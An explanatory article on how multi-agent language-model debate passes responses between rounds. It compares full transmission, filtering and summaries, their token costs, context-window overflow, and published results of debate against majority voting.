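# What language-model agents pass on between rounds of debate: full transmission, filtering and summaries

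## How a multi-agent debate works and what can pass between rounds

Multi-agent debate uses several language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer a question. Each agent is one model or one copy of a model. The agents first answer separately. They then read some record of what the others wrote and answer again. After one or more of these rounds, a vote or a judge settles the group's answer. Researchers have tried the method mostly on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, where a program can check the result, but also on medical diagnosis and grading text. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) found 141 studies of the method in searches that ended in July 2025, only 14 of them from 2023. A 2018 proposal in AI safety has the same name, but it has AI systems argue in front of a human judge, while no human takes part in the debates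 described here.

A language model retains nothing between calls, so anything an agent needs from earlier rounds must be in its prompt, the text it receives before it writes. The prompt must also fit in the model's context window, the largest amount of text it can handle in one call. A debate therefore needs a transmission rule, which determines what part of the earlier rounds goes into each agent's next prompt. The simplest rule copies everything. Other rules omit some responses or replace them with a summary.

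### The original procedure

Most later work builds on *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), which first circulated in May 2023. In round 1, every agent gets only the question and writes a response, usually some reasoning followed by an answer. In round 2, a script sends each agent the other agents' responses, with an instruction to use them as additional information, and collects a new response. The script can repeat this step with the new responses any number of times. If the agents still disagree at the end, the most frequent answer becomes the final one. The usual setting was three agents and two rounds, including the independent first round, so the agents read each other's responses only once.

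One of their examples is a word problem about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in all. Of the two agents, agent 2 got 595 in round 1. Agent 1 treated the number of rubies as unknown, subtracted 35 in the wrong place, and arrived by trial and error at 40 rubies and a total of 225. In round 2, after reading agent 2's solution, agent 1 accepted the 140 rubies but kept part of its mistake, subtracting 35 from the emeralds and answering 560. It reached 595 in round 3.

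The main experiments used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an OpenAI model from March 2023, with three agents and two rounds. In the table, "reflection" means a single agent rereads and revises its own answer, and "majority vote" means six agents answer independently and the most frequent answer is taken as the result.

| Accuracy in percent | Arithmetic | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
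| Single agent | 67.0 | 77.0 | 63.9 |
| Single agent with reflection | 72.1 | 75.0 | 57.7 |
| Majority vote, no debate | 75.0 | 81.0 | 67.0 |
| Debate | 81.8 | 85.0 | 71.1 |

These samples are small. The GSM8K figures come from 100 questions, so debate beat the vote by four questions, about one standard error of either figure. Debate also beat the vote on two further sets of GSM8K questions, by 81 to 76 and 84 to 76. With GPT-4 agents, debate beat the vote by 88 percent to 84 on MMLU and by 56 to 45 on the harder MATH benchmark.

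Du and colleagues also reran the debates with each agent seeing only the others' final answers, not their reasoning. Accuracy fell from 85.0 to 81.6 percent on GSM8K and from 71.1 to 63.0 percent on MMLU. That left debate barely above a plain vote on GSM8K and below it on MMLU. In these runs, at least, nearly all of debate's gain over voting came from sharing the reasoning.

### One round as a function

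To compare transmission rules, let *q* be the question, M_i the model that plays agent *i*, and x(i, t) the response of agent *i* in round *t*.

```
x(i, 1)    =  M_i( q )
s(i, t)    =  R_i( all responses from rounds 1 to t )
x(i, t+1)  =  M_i( q, s(i, t) )
```

R_i is the transmission rule. Its output s(i, t), the transmitted state, is the text about the debate so far that goes into agent *i*'s next prompt. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) and *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) write the update in nearly the same way, but they feed the agent's own last response and those of the others directly into the model. Defining the state on a separate line allows for rules that process the responses first, for example by filtering or summarizing them. After the last round, the group's answer is the most frequent of the agents' final answers.

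There are three ways of building the state:

- Under *full transmission* it contains every response, word for word, either from the last round only or from all rounds so far.
- Under *filtered transmission* it contains some of the responses, each of them word for word. The rule then needs a criterion, such as a confidence score (a number for how likely a response is to be right) or a fixed list of which agents read which.
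- Under *dialogue summarisation* it contains a new and shorter text in place of some or all of the responses. Usually a language model writes it.

In most designs an agent also keeps its own last response, even if the others' are filtered or summarised. A filter can remove the only correct response, but it doesn't change the responses it lets through. A summary can include something from every response and still misstate one of them or add a claim that no agent made. The answer-only debates of Du and colleagues don't fit neatly into any of the three definitions, because agents receive a copied part of each response with no new text.

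### Four choices inside a transmission rule

The designer of a debate system can choose separately which responses to pass on, how many past rounds to include, which agents receive the responses, and whether to copy the text or rewrite it. Descriptions of these systems often don't distinguish between these four choices.

The number of past rounds an agent sees is the easiest detail to misread. The formula in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* gives an agent only the previous round's responses. The code that Du and colleagues released also copies only the others' latest responses into each new message, but it adds that message to a chat history that it never trims and sends the whole history to the model every time. By round 3, an agent's prompt therefore holds the others' responses from rounds 1 and 2, along with both of its own. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent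 Systems* (2026) explicitly describes such an arrangement, in which each agent keeps its accumulated dialogue and also sees the others' last round. The difference doesn't matter in a two-round debate, which has only one earlier round to keep, but over five rounds it affects the length of the prompt and how long an early mistake stays visible.

Filtering responses and restricting who receives them can leave an agent with the same prompt. Suppose agent 1 never sees what agent 3 wrote. The designer may have left out that connection before the debate began, or a filter may have compared all the responses and rejected agent 3's. Agent 1's prompt depends on what agent 3 wrote only in the second case. Fixed connections are usually described as a directed graph. In *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, Tillmann (2025) describes the vertices as agents and an edge as meaning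 that one agent's output is visible to another. The prompt in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024) accordingly lists only the responses of the agents visible to the reader and includes the number of those agents.

Papers do not always distinguish clearly between copying responses and rewriting them. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* refers to "summarized responses from the other agents" but then defines the input as the set of those responses themselves. In practice, a filter meant to copy messages can also end up altering them. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) describes a filter in which a language model picks the responses to keep by their index numbers. When the model instead had to write out the messages to keep, performance dropped significantly because the formatting was inconsistent and information was lost.

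Summaries can be written for each agent separately or shared by all of them. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), each agent gets its own summary of the other agents' responses from the last round. One variant of ChatEval, a 2023 debate system for grading text, gives every agent the same summary. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) lists ChatEval's three modes as one-by-one, simultaneous talk, and simultaneous talk with a summariser. These modes differ in timing as well as in whether responses are rewritten, because in the one-by-one mode later speakers read what earlier ones wrote in the same round. Du and colleagues used simultaneous talk. Their script calls the agents one after another, but always gives them responses from the previous round.

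Most debate designs keep the original settings. Motger and colleagues extracted 151 designs from 141 studies. Of these, 72.2 percent connect every agent with every other, and 86.1 percent pass responses on verbatim. Another 10.6 percent summarise responses, and only a few percent do anything else, such as filtering by content. Their category for memory within a single debate covers 94.7 percent of designs, but it includes both those that keep one round and those that keep all. They conclude that the standard pattern spread by convention, with little systematic comparison to support it.

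### The three rules applied to the gem problem

With two agents there is little to select, so the following version adds an invented third agent, which repeats agent 1's answer of 225. The first two responses are condensed from the originals.

> Agent 1: Let x be the number of rubies. There are 2(x − 35) emeralds, so the total is 3x + 105. By trial and error x = 40. Answer: 225.
>
> Agent 2: Rubies: 175 − 35 = 140. Emeralds: 2 × 140 = 280. Total: 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. Answer: 595.
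>
> Agent 3 (invented): There are fewer rubies than diamonds. With 40 rubies and 10 emeralds, 175 + 40 + 10 = 225. Answer: 225.

Now take agent 1 at the start of round 2. Its own response is already in its chat history. Full transmission, with the opening words of Du and colleagues' prompt, adds this:

> These are the solutions to the problem from other agents:
>
> One agent solution: Rubies: 175 − 35 = 140. Emeralds: 2 × 140 = 280. Total: 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. Answer: 595.
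>
> One agent solution: There are fewer rubies than diamonds. With 40 rubies and 10 emeralds, 175 + 40 + 10 = 225. Answer: 225.

A filter that keeps only responses whose answer differs from the reader's own would send:

> These are the solutions to the problem from other agents:
>
> One agent solution: Rubies: 175 − 35 = 140. Emeralds: 2 × 140 = 280. Total: 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. Answer: 595.

A filter that keeps only the most popular answer would send agent 3's response instead, and agent 1 would never see the correct solution. Both filters count as filtered transmission. The definition covers the form of what is passed on but not the criterion for selecting it, and in this example whether the correct solution is passed on depends on that criterion.

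For a summary, the prompt template in *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) supplies an opening line. The rest is an invented summary of the kind a model might write for all three agents:

> Here is a summary of previous rounds:
>
> Two agents answer 225, assuming 40 rubies. One agent answers 595, with 140 rubies (175 − 35) and 280 emeralds (2 × 140). They disagree about the number of rubies.

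This summary is good because it keeps the subtraction that shows which answer is right. A shorter one might report only that two agents favour 225 and one favours 595, which would give agent 1 about as much information as agents had in the answer-only debates. In every case, the agent then receives the same closing instruction to solve the problem again.

### The baselines and the benchmarks

Any transmission rule has to do better than no transmission. Majority voting takes the most frequent answer among the agents, with or without a debate beforehand. Self-consistency, which dates from 2022, samples several independent answers from one model and takes the majority vote. When all the agents are copies of one model, a vote straight after round 1 is therefore self-consistency. A fair comparison gives both methods the same amount of computation, which is why Du and colleagues compared six independent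 responses with three agents debating for two rounds. Even this is only roughly fair, because agents in a debate also have to read, which uses extra tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that models process.

Voting fails when a model's most common answer is wrong, as in the three-agent gem problem, where the wrong answer, 225, wins by two votes to one. Otherwise voting is hard to beat. In *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate*, copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 74.5 percent on GSM8K by voting among two or three agents and 78.8 percent with eight, before any debate. *Hear Both Sides* found that the gains from voting tend to shrink beyond four agents, whereas debate benefits more from extra agents, though not consistently.

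There is also a theoretical reason to take the vote seriously. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) summarises a model by Choi and colleagues (2025) in which each agent keeps a tally of support for every possible answer and adds the answers it reads from its neighbours. If the agents are all alike, the expected share of the right answer stays the same from round to round, just as the proportions in an urn stay the same on average when a ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour. On this account, exchanging responses can make agents agree without making them more accurate. A transmission rule helps only if it favours correct answers, for instance because correct responses get past a filter more often than wrong ones. However, the tally ignores reasoning, which made the difference in Du and colleagues' experiments. In a rival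 model from the 2026 paper, one response that fits the true solution strongly enough raises the expected accuracy of the next round.

A few benchmarks recur in nearly all of this work:

- GSM8K: school-level word problems like the one about the gems, each with a single number as its answer.
- MATH: competition problems from American secondary schools, in algebra, geometry, number theory and other fields.
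- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, harder again, with whole numbers from 0 to 999 as answers. One year's two papers have only 30 questions, so a single question moves a score by more than three points.
- MMLU-Pro: a harder successor to MMLU, with up to ten answer options per question where MMLU has four.
- GPQA: multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not easily give the answer.

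## Full transmission: every agent reads every response

Full transmission can send either the last round only or the whole history, and sending the whole history uses far more tokens. From round 3 onwards, prompts with the whole history keep growing, while prompts with only the last round stay about the same length.

### Which studies send what

Formal descriptions of debate often have each agent read only the previous round's responses. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) defines the standard procedure this way, and *Augmenting Multi-Agent Communication with State Delta Trajectory* (2025) applies it to two agents over three rounds. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) use three copies of one model. Each copy gets the question, its own previous response and the other two copies' previous responses. In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) train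 copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for debate and append the previous round's answers to the question, one after another.

The text-only agents in *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* get the complete transcript, labelled by round and agent. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), which tests agents on logic puzzles, also includes a section for every previous round in its prompt. Each section lists whom each agent agreed or disagreed with and why, how each agent then adjusted its answer, and what the majority thought. Only the latest solutions appear in full.

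In the code of Du and colleagues and in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, each new message contains only the last round, but agents still see the whole history. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) also quotes only the previous round in each new message, but describes a transcript that grows every round. Readers therefore can't tell how long the prompts became from the phrase "previous-round responses" in a description of a method.

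### The cost of reading

Suppose K agents debate for R rounds and each response is L tokens long. If the script sends only the previous round's responses, every call from round 2 onwards includes K responses, counting the agent's own, or KL tokens. With K calls per round, the group reads K²L tokens per round and K²L(R − 1) over the whole debate.

If the script sends the whole history, a call in round r includes the responses of r − 1 earlier rounds, or K(r − 1)L tokens. All K agents read that much, and adding up the rounds gives the total:

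```
last round only:   K²L(R − 1)
whole history:     K²L(1 + 2 + ... + (R − 1))  =  K²LR(R − 1)/2
```

Doubling the number of agents quadruples the total, whether agents read only the last round or the whole history. Doubling the number of rounds roughly doubles the total if they read only the last round, and roughly quadruples it if they read the whole history. In a debate of R rounds, the whole-history total is R/2 times the last-round total, so the two are equal after two rounds and differ by a factor of 2.5 after five.

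The table gives an example with three agents, five rounds and responses of 650 tokens each (nearly 500 English words). It includes only the responses that agents read.

| Round | One call, last round only | One call, whole history | All three agents, last round only | All three agents, whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,950 | 1,950 | 5,850 | 5,850 |
| 3 | 1,950 | 3,900 | 5,850 | 11,700 |
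| 4 | 1,950 | 5,850 | 5,850 | 17,550 |
| 5 | 1,950 | 7,800 | 5,850 | 23,400 |
| Total | | | 23,400 | 58,500 |

With the whole history, round 5 alone costs as much reading as the entire debate does with last-round messages.

The formulas leave out the question, the instructions and the agents' output. *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (2025) gives a fuller formula for last-round messages, which includes the question and the agents' output but assumes that agents don't reread their own responses. In the example, this assumption lowers the number of tokens read from 23,400 to 15,600, and the agents write another 9,750.

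Measured token counts are close to these estimates. *Cross-Modal Memory Compression* recorded 59,200 tokens per question on GSM8K for three agents over five rounds with the whole history, which corresponds to responses of roughly 650 tokens. In *GroupDebate* (2024), going from one round to four with four agents multiplied the number of tokens by 17 on GSM8K, 19 on MMLU and 29 on arithmetic. If all responses were equally long, the multiple would be at most 16 for agents that read only the last round's messages and at most 28 for agents that read the whole history, so these agents were probably rereading older rounds as well. With four rounds, going from one agent to eight multiplied the number of tokens by between 36 and 49.

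Ferreira and colleagues compared a debate among three agents over three rounds with self-consistency over nine independent responses, so both methods generated nine responses. Debate produced only 1.06 times as much new text, but its prompts used roughly ten times as many tokens. In total, it processed 3.4 times as many tokens and took 1.6 times as long.

### Total cost and prompt length are different limits

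The context window limits each call separately. In the example, an agent in round 5 reads 7,800 tokens of history and writes 650 more, so its context window must fit 8,450 tokens plus the question. The 58,500 tokens are spread over twelve calls, four for each agent. This total determines the bill and much of the running time, but it doesn't have to fit in one context window.

*Cross-Modal Memory Compression* confuses total tokens with tokens per call when it argues that a total of about 59,500 tokens exceeds typical context windows. By its own formula, one call in round 5 contains only about 8,000 tokens of history. With the question and the new response added, that could overflow an 8,192-token window, but the history would fill only about a quarter of a 32,768-token window. In round 5, the full-text agents worked from a truncated history because the transcript had supposedly outgrown the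 window, so their accuracy isn't a clean measure of full transmission.

A debate that fits within the window can still require excessive computation. With forty agents, five rounds and 650-token responses, the longest prompt would contain 104,000 tokens of history, which fits into a 131,072-token window, but the agents would process 10.4 million tokens in total to answer a single question.

### When the transcript overflows the window

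Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, can reach the token limit with just three agents. Ferreira and colleagues ran into this problem when testing 23 open-weight models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. They compared three-round debates among three, five and seven agents with votes among the same number of independent responses. Some models produced tens of thousands of tokens per turn, but the software running them allowed only 16,000 to 32,000 tokens per call.

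Once the transcript had nearly filled the context window, there was no room for a new response. The agents returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked wrong. No error message appeared, so debate appeared to have made the agents worse. This happened to five models, all long-form reasoners. When seven Qwen3.5-27B agents debated, between 93 and 100 percent of final-round responses were empty on GSM8K, MMLU and a biography-writing task.

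This effect accounted for most of debate's apparent deficit against voting. Across 276 pairs of runs, debate at first scored 1.84 percentage points below voting. Leaving out the affected runs reduced the gap to 0.30 points, and repeating them with a 131,000-token window reduced it to 0.06. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B on GPQA rose from 0.24 to 0.82 when the window grew from 16,000 to 131,000 tokens. The lower figure is about what random guessing would score on four-option questions, so it could easily be mistaken for a failure of reasoning.

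Ferreira and colleagues also varied the context window in steps. The accuracy of the Qwen3.5 models recovered steadily as the share of empty responses fell to zero, while models whose transcripts already fitted showed no change. This strongly suggests that overflow caused the deficit. With the corrected runs, three-agent debate averaged 84.4 percent on four tasks, about the same as the 84.8 percent averaged by a vote among nine responses.

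They recommend a context window at least as large as the number of agents times the number of rounds times the maximum length of a response. For three agents, three rounds and a limit of 40,960 tokens per response, that comes to 368,640 tokens, nearly three times the largest window they could run. Actual responses were shorter than the limit, but prompts in round 3 still reached 100,000 to 112,000 tokens, and the software had to reduce the space for the new response so that both fit in the window.

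A different length limit distorted one comparison in debate's favour. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, eight reasoning models ran with 4,096 tokens for their chain of thought instead of 40,960, because the software didn't recognise their names. Independent responses often broke off halfway through a derivation. The limit affected debating agents less, since in later rounds they could build on each other's answers and finish early. Debate scored 3.2 points higher than voting under this limit, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. With the full 40,960 tokens, debate scored 54.3 percent and voting 54.9. Published comparisons of debate and voting are therefore hard to interpret unless they report how many responses were empty or cut off.

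### Reading within a round or across rounds

In the debates described so far, all agents answer at the same time. They can also take turns, as in ChatEval's one-by-one mode. Zargari Marandi (2026) compared these arrangements in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, using the same prompts, models and settings for each.

The agents were Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, each with about 3 billion parameters, and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss. They discussed 20 news events, each paired with a month of US core inflation data, and estimated the event's effect on inflation. Each debate lasted two rounds, and five repetitions per event gave 100 debates for each of four conditions:

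- *Within-round*: agents speak in turn and see only what others have already written in the current round.
- *Cross-round*: agents in round 2 see all the responses from round 1, but nothing from the current round.
- *Rank-adaptive cross-round*: as in cross-round, but a judge model (Mistral, 7 billion parameters) scores the round 1 responses. Higher-scoring agents tend to speak earlier in round 2, and the lowest-scoring one stays silent.
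- *No interaction*: agents never see each other's responses.

In all four conditions, the judge also picked the better of two drafts for every turn. Within-round reading uses the fewest tokens of the three forms of contact. The first speaker reads nothing and the last reads K − 1 responses, so the total is LRK(K − 1)/2 tokens, or 9,750 in the earlier example. But the agents can't run in parallel, because each has to wait for the one before it.

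Zargari Marandi used three measures, each between 0 and 1. The first is the share of turns that name another agent and contain "agree", "disagree", "challenge" or "support". The second, diversity, is how little the agents' responses overlap in vocabulary. The third, convergence, is the relative fall in the variance of their forecasts from round 1 to round 2, or 0 if the variance rose.

| | Turns that refer to a peer | Diversity | Convergence |
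|---|---|---|---|
| Within-round | 0.320 | 0.663 | 0.434 |
| Cross-round | 0.282 | 0.640 | 0.359 |
| Rank-adaptive cross-round | 0.256 | 0.639 | 0.647 |
| No interaction | (not applicable) | 0.717 | 0.325 |

Agents referred to each other somewhat more often when they could read responses from the current round, but the difference of 0.038 from cross-round wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.069). Convergence didn't differ significantly either, and neither arrangement brought the forecasts together significantly more than no interaction did. Agents with no interaction probably scored as high as 0.325 because the convergence measure counts chance narrowing and ignores chance widening. All three forms of contact clearly reduced the diversity of vocabulary.

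Only the rank-adaptive condition had a strong effect on convergence, exceeding plain cross-round by 0.288 (p < 0.001). Zargari Marandi recommends it where consensus is the goal. But the debate ended after round 2, and the two agents that still spoke in that round had the same round 1 responses available as in the plain version. The speaking order shouldn't matter much either, since no agent could read responses from the current round. The remaining difference is that the lowest-scoring agent no longer contributed a forecast. Much of the apparent agreement may therefore come from removing a divergent forecast before calculating the variance. The experiment also didn't measure whether the forecasts were right, so it can't show which arrangement gives better answers.

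### Whether an agent gains from rereading its own replies

Under full transmission an agent usually rereads its own responses along with everyone else's, and in the three-agent example they make up a third of what it reads. The most detailed evidence on whether rereading its own responses helps a model comes from ordinary chats between one person and one model. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from two public collections. Four models, from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, answered the user's later messages again with different parts of the history. GPT-5 then judged each new answer against the one written with the full history.

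The model often gave better answers when it saw one-sentence summaries of its earlier replies instead of the complete replies. Keeping only the most recent exchange often worked about as well as keeping everything. Quality fell modestly when the model saw all of the user's messages but none of its own replies, and fell a lot when it saw no history. Part of the explanation is that 36.4 percent of the messages could be answered without seeing any earlier ones.

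A model's earlier replies can also make its later ones worse, which Huang and colleagues call context pollution. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP, then asked for t-SNE instead. The model wrote correct t-SNE code when it couldn't see its earlier reply, but when it could, it carried over a setting from the UMAP code that caused a bug. A classifier model detected some form of pollution in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3 percent).

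To test whether long prompts in general were to blame, Huang and colleagues took the 96 cases in the three most common categories and replaced the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The classifier then found no pollution in any of them. Some of these cases might have disappeared in any rerun, since the test included only replies already flagged as faulty, but chance is unlikely to explain all 96. The pollution seems to come from the content of the earlier replies rather than the length of the prompt.

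One of their experiments, which is closer to debate, used GSM8K problems whose details the user revealed one message at a time. Models do much worse this way than when they see the complete problem at once, partly because they guess at missing details and then stick to the guess. Removing the models' earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy.

It's unclear how far this carries over to debate. In a chat, the user keeps asking for new things, so an old reply may be irrelevant to the latest request. In a debate, the question stays the same, so an agent's last response is always relevant, and it contains the reasoning that the agent is supposed to check. But the agent could instead solve the problem again from scratch, since every prompt includes the question.

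Batra and colleagues used three models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters to compare debate with a control in which each agent reread only its own last response for the same three rounds. Llama-3.1-8B became less accurate in this control. Du and colleagues also found in 2023 that a single agent that revised its own answer did worse on GSM8K and MMLU than one that answered only once, although it did better on arithmetic.

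Batra and colleagues also swapped labels in the prompt, so that another agent's response appeared as the reader's own previous response and vice versa, without changing the wording of either. In all three models, labeling a response as the reader's own raised the odds of the answer it supported, relative to the competing answer, by a factor of about 2.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, 3.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 for Gemma-4-E4B. Moving the response to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. An agent that rereads its own earlier response therefore gives it extra weight, which can keep the agent from changing its answer when two peers disagree, whether that answer is right or wrong.

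### The case for sending everything

The main argument for full transmission is that no information is lost between rounds. If one agent finds the decisive step, such as the subtraction in the gem problem, every other agent reads it in its original wording. Anyone investigating why an agent changed its answer can also look up exactly what it read.

Full transmission also works without a judge or a summariser, either of which can introduce errors. Summarising doesn't always save time. In *Cross-Modal Memory Compression*, debates between copies of InternVL-8B on GSM8K took 154 seconds per question with summaries and 146 with the full text, although the summaries cut the number of tokens by about 70 percent.

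Pulici and colleagues chose full transmission for practical reasons. The system they built on had used a summariser, and they acknowledge that summaries had brought modest improvements. But a summariser would have meant running an additional model, and the responses of their few agents fitted easily into the context window. They would consider using a summariser for larger groups. They didn't present these reasons as evidence that full transmission is more accurate.

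For short debates, the length of the prompt is rarely a problem. Even Llama 3.2, one of the 3-billion-parameter models in Zargari Marandi's experiment, has a context window of 131,072 tokens, more than fifteen times the length of the longest call in the five-round example. Most debates could also stop much earlier. Ferreira and colleagues tested ten mixed teams of three models on four tasks and found that average accuracy was 84.6 percent after one round and 87.2 after two, then stayed between 87.0 and 87.5 up to round 5. At round 2, each agent has only three responses to read, and there is no older history to leave out.

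The case for full transmission is weaker for reasoning models with very long responses, for large groups and for debates over many rounds. It also depends on agents being able to recognise a good argument, because they receive all the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

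## What reading the other agents does to an agent's answer

An agent that changes its answer after reading the others may have found an error in its own work, or it may have followed the majority. If agents respond only to how many others disagree with them, as the strongest theoretical case against debate assumes, passing on full reasoning wastes tokens.

### A model of agents that count answers

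Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give the tally model mentioned earlier an exact form. Each agent has a positive number for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's number divided by the total. (Formally, the numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, from which the agent draws its answer probabilities before it draws an answer.) The basic version has four premises:

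- All agents start with the same numbers, because they are copies of one model.
- Each agent draws its answer independently, given its current numbers.
- Every agent reads every answer, including its own.
- For each answer it reads, right or wrong, an agent adds 1 to that answer's number, whatever the reasoning behind it.

Suppose three agents choose between a right and a wrong answer and start with the numbers 3 and 2. Each is right with probability 3/5, or 0.6. After round 1, every agent adds three answers to its total of 5:

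| Right answers in round 1 | Probability | New numbers (right, wrong) | Chance of being right in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 6, 2 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 5, 3 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 4, 4 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.064 | 3, 5 | 0.375 |

Weighted by their probabilities, the chances in the last column average exactly 0.6. This is no accident of the numbers. If an agent's numbers add up to S and it reads n answers, each right with probability p, its expected chance of being right next time is

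```
(S·p + n·p) / (S + n)  =  p
```

Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale. The same step applies to every later round, so the agents' expected accuracy stays at 0.6 however long they debate.

A vote does better without any debate. If three agents answer independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. The advantage grows with the number of voters. With 200 such agents, the majority is right at least 98 percent of the time, according to Choi and colleagues' formula.

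The theorem is about the average accuracy of individual agents, not about a vote taken after the debate. In the example, a vote after round 2 is right with probability 0.642, slightly less than before the exchange, because agents that have read the same answers tend to be wrong at the same time. If each agent started with a 0.4 chance of being right, the exchange would instead raise the vote's accuracy slightly, from 0.352 to 0.358.

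The result also holds under a weaker version of the last premise. Agents could give a well-argued response twice the weight of a poorly argued one, and their expected accuracy would stay the same as long as the well-argued responses were right no more often than the others. Any change in expected accuracy therefore depends on whether agents give more weight to right answers than to wrong ones.

### Debate against voting

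Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, with each agent reading all responses from the previous round. The table gives the accuracy of the group's answer in percent after two and five exchanges. (The two-round debates of Du and colleagues had only one exchange.)

| | Qwen: vote | Qwen: 2 exchanges | Qwen: 5 exchanges | Llama: vote | Llama: 2 exchanges | Llama: 5 exchanges |
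|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 88.7 | 83.3 | 87.3 | 79.3 | 78.0 |
| MMLU, medicine | 79.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 78.7 | 74.6 |
| MMLU, formal logic | 54.0 | 55.6 | 47.6 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 50.0 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.3 | 67.7 | 63.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 83.0 | 85.7 | 84.3 | 78.0 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
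| HH-RLHF (choosing the better reply) | 48.7 | 49.7 | 50.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 | 52.7 |
| Average | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.6 |

The vote has the best average for both models. For Qwen, though, two exchanges trail the vote only because of the two mathematics benchmarks. On the other five, two exchanges average 70.3 percent and the vote 69.1. Each benchmark has 100 to 300 questions, so a gap of a point or two on any one of them means little.

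The mathematics results are also worse than the theory predicts. Agents that merely counted answers would keep their average accuracy, and on most benchmarks the accuracy curves are nearly flat from round to round. But Qwen's arithmetic curve starts at 54.0 percent, while a single agent working alone scored 81.4. The curves apparently begin after the first exchange, which would mean that this exchange lowered accuracy by 27 points. Responses were limited to 512 tokens, so truncated answers may explain part of the drop.

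Choi and colleagues tested the prediction more directly on the formal logic questions by running the same round five times from the same starting point. In six such comparisons, the change in average accuracy ranged from a drop of half a point to a gain of about two points, close to the prediction.

The scoring method can also determine whether debate or voting comes out ahead. With the answer-extraction method of Du and colleagues, Qwen scored 75.3 percent on GSM8K with debate and 67.0 percent with voting. When every agent had to put its final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0 percent and debate 88.7 percent. Some of debate's early lead over voting may therefore have come from answers that were easier for a program to find.

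*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It tested five debate frameworks on nine benchmarks with four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. Compared with a single agent told to think step by step, no framework did significantly better in more than 20 percent of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Self-consistency was usually better still. The paper describes the original debate method of Du and colleagues as worse than the single agent on all nine benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, but its own results show the method ahead on GSM8K (94.9 to 93.6) and MATH (75.4 to 72.9).

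The comparison also reflects a difference in prompts, because two of the five frameworks, including the original one, don't tell agents to think step by step. On MMLU, that instruction alone raised a single GPT-4o-mini agent's score from 65.3 to 80.7 percent, while debate without it reached 74.7 percent.

### Whether agents weigh reasons or count heads

To separate the effect of peers from the effect of a second attempt, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five GPT-4o agents answer 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. On the 1,040 questions where the agents disagreed, each agent then answered again under three separate conditions:

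| Percent | Agents that changed their answer | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Accuracy of the vote, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | | 36.9 | 76.2 |
| Reconsidering alone | 37.0 | 42.2 | 77.4 |
| Seeing the others' answers | 46.9 | 44.5 | 77.2 |
| Seeing answers and reasoning | 50.6 | 45.9 | 77.4 |

More than a third of the agents changed their answer when they reconsidered it without reading anyone else's, so counting changes after a debate greatly overstates how much agents influence each other. Reading the other agents' responses raised individual accuracy by 3.7 points over reconsidering alone, but it did not improve the accuracy of the group's vote and used 57 percent more tokens. Agents could produce the same pattern by copying the majority, since copying moves weaker agents towards the group's answer without changing that answer.

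Hao and colleagues then varied how many of an agent's four peers were right. Agents answered correctly in 5.6 percent of cases when no peers were right, 14.0 percent when one was, 61.2 percent when two were and 89.2 percent when three were. A single right response against three wrong ones therefore helped little. The number of right peers matters a great deal, as the counting model assumes and Estornell and Liu's 2024 theory of echo chambers predicts.

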